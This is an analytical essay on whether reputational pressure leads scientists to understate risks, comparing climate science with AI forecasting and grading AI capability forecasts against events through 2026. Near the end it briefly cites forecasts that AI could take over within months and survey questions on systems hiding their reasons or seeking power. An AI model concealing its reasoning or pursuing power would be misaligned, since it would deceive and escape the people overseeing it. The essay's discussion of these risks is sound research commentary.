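*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

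The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, though critics of such talk had feared they would. In the second experiment, ratings of the severity of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

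This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not immediately make readers complacent about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a survey respondent can give two dangers high ratings, while a regulator with a fixed staff may have to neglect one of them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health engages the public better than talk of extinction. They work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, so they have experience of persuasion and a professional interest in the answer. If they are right, people who want only public support have little reason to talk about extinction, so those who do are somewhat more likely to be sincere.

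Neither team measured how giving such a warning affects a scientist's credibility. Someone could test this by repeating Kotcher's experiment with a fictional AI researcher who, depending on the version, puts the chance of extinction at 0.1, 5 or 50 per cent, or calls the idea absurd.

### The public is not the hiring committee

All these experiments tested members of the public, but researchers may fear colleagues and funders more than the public. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a survey in which 29 per cent of scientists said they engaged in advocacy and 58 per cent said they were willing to. Reasons for holding back included fear of a reprimand from their institutes or peers. *Advocacy defending science or destroying it* contrasts the public's broad support for climate advocacy with scientists' mixed views.

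A small loss of credibility can also matter more when competing for a job than in a newspaper. Suppose a university hires only applicants whose scores fall in the top 1 per cent, and scores follow a bell curve. An average applicant has a 1 per cent chance of being hired. If a controversial public statement lowers that applicant's score by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as the vague caveat lowered trust in its source, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. A newspaper reader would hardly notice a loss of credibility that small, but it would reduce the applicant's chance of being hired by about 40 per cent.

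An experiment could measure this penalty by sending reviewers or hiring committees applications that are identical except that some mention an article warning about extinction and others mention an article dismissing the risk. Qiu and colleagues analysed AI conference reviewers' scores and found no penalty for bold abstracts, but overselling a new method is more ordinary than predicting human extinction, so the finding may not apply to such predictions.

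### Scientific reticence

Climate scientists have been making public predictions about a global danger since the 1980s, long enough for others to check some of them. In 2007 the climate modeller James Hansen argued that "scientific reticence" was keeping scientists from explaining how dangerous the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could be. He described pressure to write papers "larded with caveats" and a habit of changing estimates only gradually as evidence came in. Large assessments encouraged more caution because thousands of scientists had to reach a consensus. He thought many scientists preferred staying in a "comfort zone" where nobody could prove them even slightly wrong.

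Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, pointed out a gap in this argument, since a scientist who only wants to avoid mistakes should fear predicting too little as much as predicting too much. Hansen's answer, in his 2009 book, was that scientists feel the danger of "crying wolf" more immediately than the danger of "fiddling while Rome burns". A false alarm can embarrass a scientist within months, while a failure to warn may not come to light until after they retire.

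In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of trying to create panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and an ozone hole comparable to some of Antarctica's did open over the Arctic in 2011.

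Brysse and colleagues think the pressure also comes from within science. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so a frightening conclusion feels unscientific and has to meet a higher standard of evidence. Scientists who announce one also risk losing their colleagues' trust, in a profession where reputation matters most. They call the result "erring on the side of least drama". In one example that involved no industry or politics, some geologists resisted the proposal that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because the idea was so spectacular. One opponent wrote that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for familiar causes first.

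Brysse and colleagues also suggest that people may judge women more harshly than men for sounding alarmed, because they more readily dismiss a woman as emotional. The American and Dutch experiments on advocacy cannot test this because Dave Wilson and the Dutch professor were both men.

### The predictions they checked

Brysse and colleagues mainly used other researchers' comparisons of predictions with later events. Most of the predictions came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that periodically assesses climate research.

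| | What the IPCC expected | What researchers later found |
|---|---|---|
| **Sea level** | A rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | A rise of 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| **Temperature** | A range of possible warming (2001 report) | Warming of 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| **Arctic summer sea ice** | A gradual decline (models in the 2007 report) | A faster retreat by 2007 than in any of the models |
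| **Hurricanes** | Stronger storms likely in future (2007 report) | An expert review in 2010 broadly agreed, in slightly weaker terms |

These comparisons are good evidence against the accusation that the IPCC systematically exaggerated, but weaker evidence of a general bias towards caution. Temperature, the most basic prediction, fell within the expected range. dana1981 (2013) also defended the panel's temperature projections as accurate in *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think*. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge this but base their conclusion on the three reports that followed.

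The errors are also related to each other. The studies behind the paper found that sea level, ocean heat and ice loss from the great ice sheets had all exceeded expectations. If these were independent, and each was equally likely to come in above or below expectations, all three would exceed them one time in eight. But water expands as it warms, and melting ice sheets add water to the sea, so a single mistake about heat or ice could account for much of the pattern. Sixteen years is also a short time over which to judge a climate forecast.

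The best evidence of how caution enters a report comes from the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in its 2007 report. Observers had recently seen parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models allowed. The scientists writing the report did not trust the models, and better methods had not yet passed peer review, so they assumed that ice would keep flowing at a roughly constant rate. They predicted that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat about what they had left out. A reader who missed the caveat would have taken 0.59 metres as the worst case, but individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who worked on the report told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. They may have been right, and nobody will know the true figure until 2100.

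Interviews also provided some evidence that scientists' public claims differed from their private beliefs. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in 2009 that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often "actually worse than those in the report". If he was right, a whole committee engaged in preference falsification, but his remark is one scientist's impression of what others thought. The oil company BP helped fund the research by Brysse and colleagues, but its interests would hardly explain a conclusion that climate change may be worse than scientists say.

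### How far the comparison reaches AI

AI researchers have similar reasons to fear a false alarm. Conitzer described colleagues who avoided anything resembling hype because broken promises had already hurt the field, much as NASA became wary after 1992. Joint statements about AI can also leave out the worst possibilities, as the IPCC's range for sea level did. The 2015 open letter, for example, mentioned only "potential pitfalls".

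Climate scientists share physical models and can compare their forecasts with sea levels measured to the millimetre. Every few years, they publish formal assessments of what they expect and how confident they are. AI researchers have no agreed theory of how a much more capable system would behave, and no series of assessments long enough to check in the same way. Even if they were erring on the side of least drama, nobody could yet measure the error as Brysse and colleagues tried to.

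The pressures on climate scientists also mostly push in one direction, toward caution. An ozone chemist who contributed to the IPCC's reports said that the fossil fuel industry "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer after the panel's 1995 report attributed warming to human activity. Santer was the lead author of the chapter that made the attribution. Such attacks reinforced the caution that scientists had already learned from each other. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

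The pressures on AI researchers conflict. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build and sell it, whereas few climate scientists sell fossil fuels. Among colleagues who take extinction seriously, the same concern for reputation could lead a researcher to make more dramatic claims.

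## Old claims checked against what happened

AI researchers have made many forecasts about what machines will do by a given date, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Like the climate predictions that Brysse and colleagues checked, these forecasts can show in which direction a field's public claims tend to err. If researchers' mistakes are random, milestones should arrive earlier than forecast about as often as later. A consistent error in one direction suggests a shared bias but doesn't reveal its cause, since researchers could share a bias as easily from lacking the same information as from fearing the same referees.

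### How to test for a lean

Someone who gives a milestone a median date of 2040 thinks it is as likely to arrive before then as after. If ten such forecasts were unbiased and independent, nine or more would err in the same direction only about 2 per cent of the time, as with ten coin tosses. But forecasts about AI are not independent, because one unexpected improvement in language models can bring forward translation, programming and mathematics together. Ten early arrivals may therefore have a single cause.

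The date of the check also matters. Suppose that in 2020 researchers gave each of 100 milestones a median arrival date of 2040, and that 50 will arrive before then and 50 after. By 2030 perhaps 20 have arrived, all ahead of their median date, and no milestone can miss that date until 2040. Judged on these results alone, the researchers would look far too cautious. Collecting only predictions whose deadlines had passed unmet would create the opposite bias, because every example would be an overclaim. A fairer check compares the number of arrivals with the probability the researchers gave for 2030. If they gave each milestone a 20 per cent chance of arriving by then, 20 arrivals would match their forecast.

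### Early forecasts of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

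A twenty-year forecast is convenient for a researcher's reputation because the date is near enough to interest funders and far enough away that the researcher may have retired before anyone can check it. But twenty years is also a natural guess when a problem seems solvable and nobody yet knows how to solve it, and non-experts with no grants to win guessed the same.

Most of the early forecasts that can now be checked were too bold. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes I. J. Good's 1965 opinion that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably arrive within the twentieth century, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by around 2010. Simon's date for a computer chess champion was also too early. The site lists only failed and unresolved forecasts, so it cannot show how often bold forecasters were right. It also attributes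 to Minsky the three-to-eight-year forecast that he denied making.

According to Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres saw no need to panic over AI Impacts' median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, partly because a 2012 study had found experts no more accurate than the public. But if researchers cannot predict AI, the true risk could as easily be above their estimate as below it.

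### The moving date

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. Grace and colleagues found that the even-odds date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they could, they would revise it at once. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they are adjusting too slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes expert surveys as showing "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates", but its own figures don't fully support this. The date for even odds was about mid-century in a survey from 2012 and 2013, and later,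 at 2061, in the 2016 survey. It then moved by only one year before the 13-year jump in 2023.

Researchers also moved their forecasts for particular tasks in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with a constant pressure to sound cautious. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later surveys gave 15 a later date and three an earlier one. Part of that delay is unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 would forecast that an unsolved task would be solved in 2020. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11.

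The dates are also imprecise because they depend on how the question was worded. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. That difference is larger than the change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, a year of rapid progress. Wording cannot explain the change between surveys, because even the half with the later date expected human-level AI sooner than the combined 2022 respondents had.

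### Milestones that came early

Researchers' largest known error concerns mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in 2024 and presented the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Their median date for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, then thirty years away, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI solved the one on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. A computer had checked the proof, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

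Respondents in 2023 also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did somewhat better. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The early solution does not by itself refute the 10 per cent forecast.

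Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He later compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics** | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| **Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
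| **Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time** | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| **Share of work tasks done with AI's help** | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| **Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's figures for the two tests were already higher than those of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Every forecast in the table was too slow. But they all cover the same short period of fast progress, so they are much weaker evidence of a permanent tendency to underestimate AI than forecasts from five separate decades would be. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

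Other comparisons show smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts for several benchmarks were fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

### Dates that passed unmet

Bold forecasts have kept failing too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, another anonymous site, had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026. The forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. For 2025, Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

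Five unbiased forecasts would split at least four to one about 38 per cent of the time, so this record alone cannot establish a bias. The site also chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to be extreme. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, so Amodei's date was wrong by much less than Hinton's, at least for Amodei's own company. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18.

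The most detailed bold forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon surpassing people at everything. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a later update raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Other parts of the scenario were too slow. For example, it predicted that the largest AI company would have yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

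A high benchmark score also does not mean that AI can do the corresponding job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

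Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and one employer's standards cannot represent all office work. Still, the test suggests why forecasters err in both directions. They have recently underestimated progress on tasks with a definite answer, such as a proof or a program that a computer can check. But they have been too bold in predicting that machines would replace people in jobs where success is harder to define. Judging the field's bias only by mathematics would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it only by radiology.

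### Forecasts that are still open

Since at least 2011, Shane Legg has given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 he raised his estimate for a "Minimal AGI" before 2028 to a provisional 65 per cent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

The outcome will not show whether Legg was right to give AGI by 2028 a 50 per cent chance, but it can favour his forecast or a competing one. Suppose a colleague put the chance at 5 per cent. If AGI arrives by then, Legg will have given the outcome ten times the probability that the colleague did. If it doesn't, the colleague will have given the outcome 95 per cent and Legg 50, which is only 1.9 times as much. Legg could therefore gain a lot of credibility if AGI arrives and lose rather little if it doesn't, as could anyone who makes an early forecast of something that others think improbable.

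The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could outperform the best engineers moved later, to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to roughly 2032, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original estimates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, the automation of coding, moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) said, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

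The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

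Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now caused about 80 per cent of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent.

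Each step is uncertain. METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. With the same 80 per cent share, AI would have raised the rate to between 1.08 and 2.5 times the old one, which ranges from almost no effect to one much larger than the forecasters assumed. METR also removed from the public version the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible mistakes in their modelling, and could not work out why their earlier model had been wrong.

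Others revised their forecasts at about the same time. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Many others remained skeptical. Several of these revisions were reactions to the METR report, so they are not fully independent of one another. They are also still forecasts, so they can't count as evidence that earlier forecasts were too cautious until the predicted systems exist.

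### Reputation or ignorance

People with no standing in AI research mostly forecast its progress worse than AI experts did. They should have done better if a fear of looking foolish had made researchers too cautious. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters were also more doubtful about a sharp acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20 per cent chance that six years of AI progress could soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

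There is at least one apparent exception. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat their own forecasting record by 2028, earlier than other groups expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report differs greatly from this summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

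Comparing researchers with outsiders is also an imperfect test, because outsiders learn about AI from researchers. If respectable researchers avoid talking about rapid progress, superforecasters who read their work could adopt the same caution without worrying about peer review themselves. But the forecasters' own explanations suggest that they made ordinary mistakes. Todd did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Many forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend.

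The Cybench forecasts were too low partly because forecasters overestimated how reluctant companies would be to risk their reputations by reporting high scores. Epoch AI found that many forecasters expected companies to hide such scores, because evidence of hacking ability would invite scrutiny.

Anonymous surveys provide another partial test of whether researchers hid their real expectations. AI Impacts told its 2023 respondents that it would anonymize the results. If it did the same in 2024, a researcher could have forecast a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 without any colleague knowing. The median forecast was still about 2054, so concealment explains the error poorly. Company leaders who forecast under their own names were slightly too early. They had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but they could also see models that nobody outside their companies had used, and in this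 period their forecasts were more accurate than those of the public or the superforecasters. Only randomly assigning forecasters to answer anonymously or by name could separate the effect of being named from these other differences.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring forecasts, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. He says high-status forecasters have little reason to be more exact, because "more often, they risk losing status if they are wrong". The AAAI panel's "low likelihood" of radical outcomes in 2009 was similarly vague, and no later event could prove it wrong. Scorekeepers therefore mostly grade people who gave numbers and dates, and the record may leave out the most respectable researchers.

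### Why these outcomes do not settle extinction

The probability that AI causes human extinction this century is the probability that people build sufficiently powerful AI multiplied by the probability that such AI would kill everyone. Capability milestones are mainly evidence about the first. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38 per cent chance, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts. A superforecaster could have reached about 0.4 per cent by giving powerful AI a 10 per cent chance of being built and a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone if it was. If the events of 2026 then raised the first figure to 90 per cent, the total would rise to 3.6 per cent, even though the superforecaster's view of how dangerous such AI would be had not changed.

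A superforecaster who had instead started with 95 per cent and 0.4 per cent would hardly need to revise. The surprise in mathematics therefore gives skeptics about extinction a reason to reconsider only if they were relying on slow progress. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys treated the speed of progress and the risk as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023 their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

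Some claims about danger can be partly checked. In 2023, 61 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Respondents also estimated the chance that some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. Researchers will be able to compare both answers with real systems. A system that hid its reasons or sought power would support part of the argument for extinction risk, but it would not show how often such a system would escape control, or whether people could stop it if it did.
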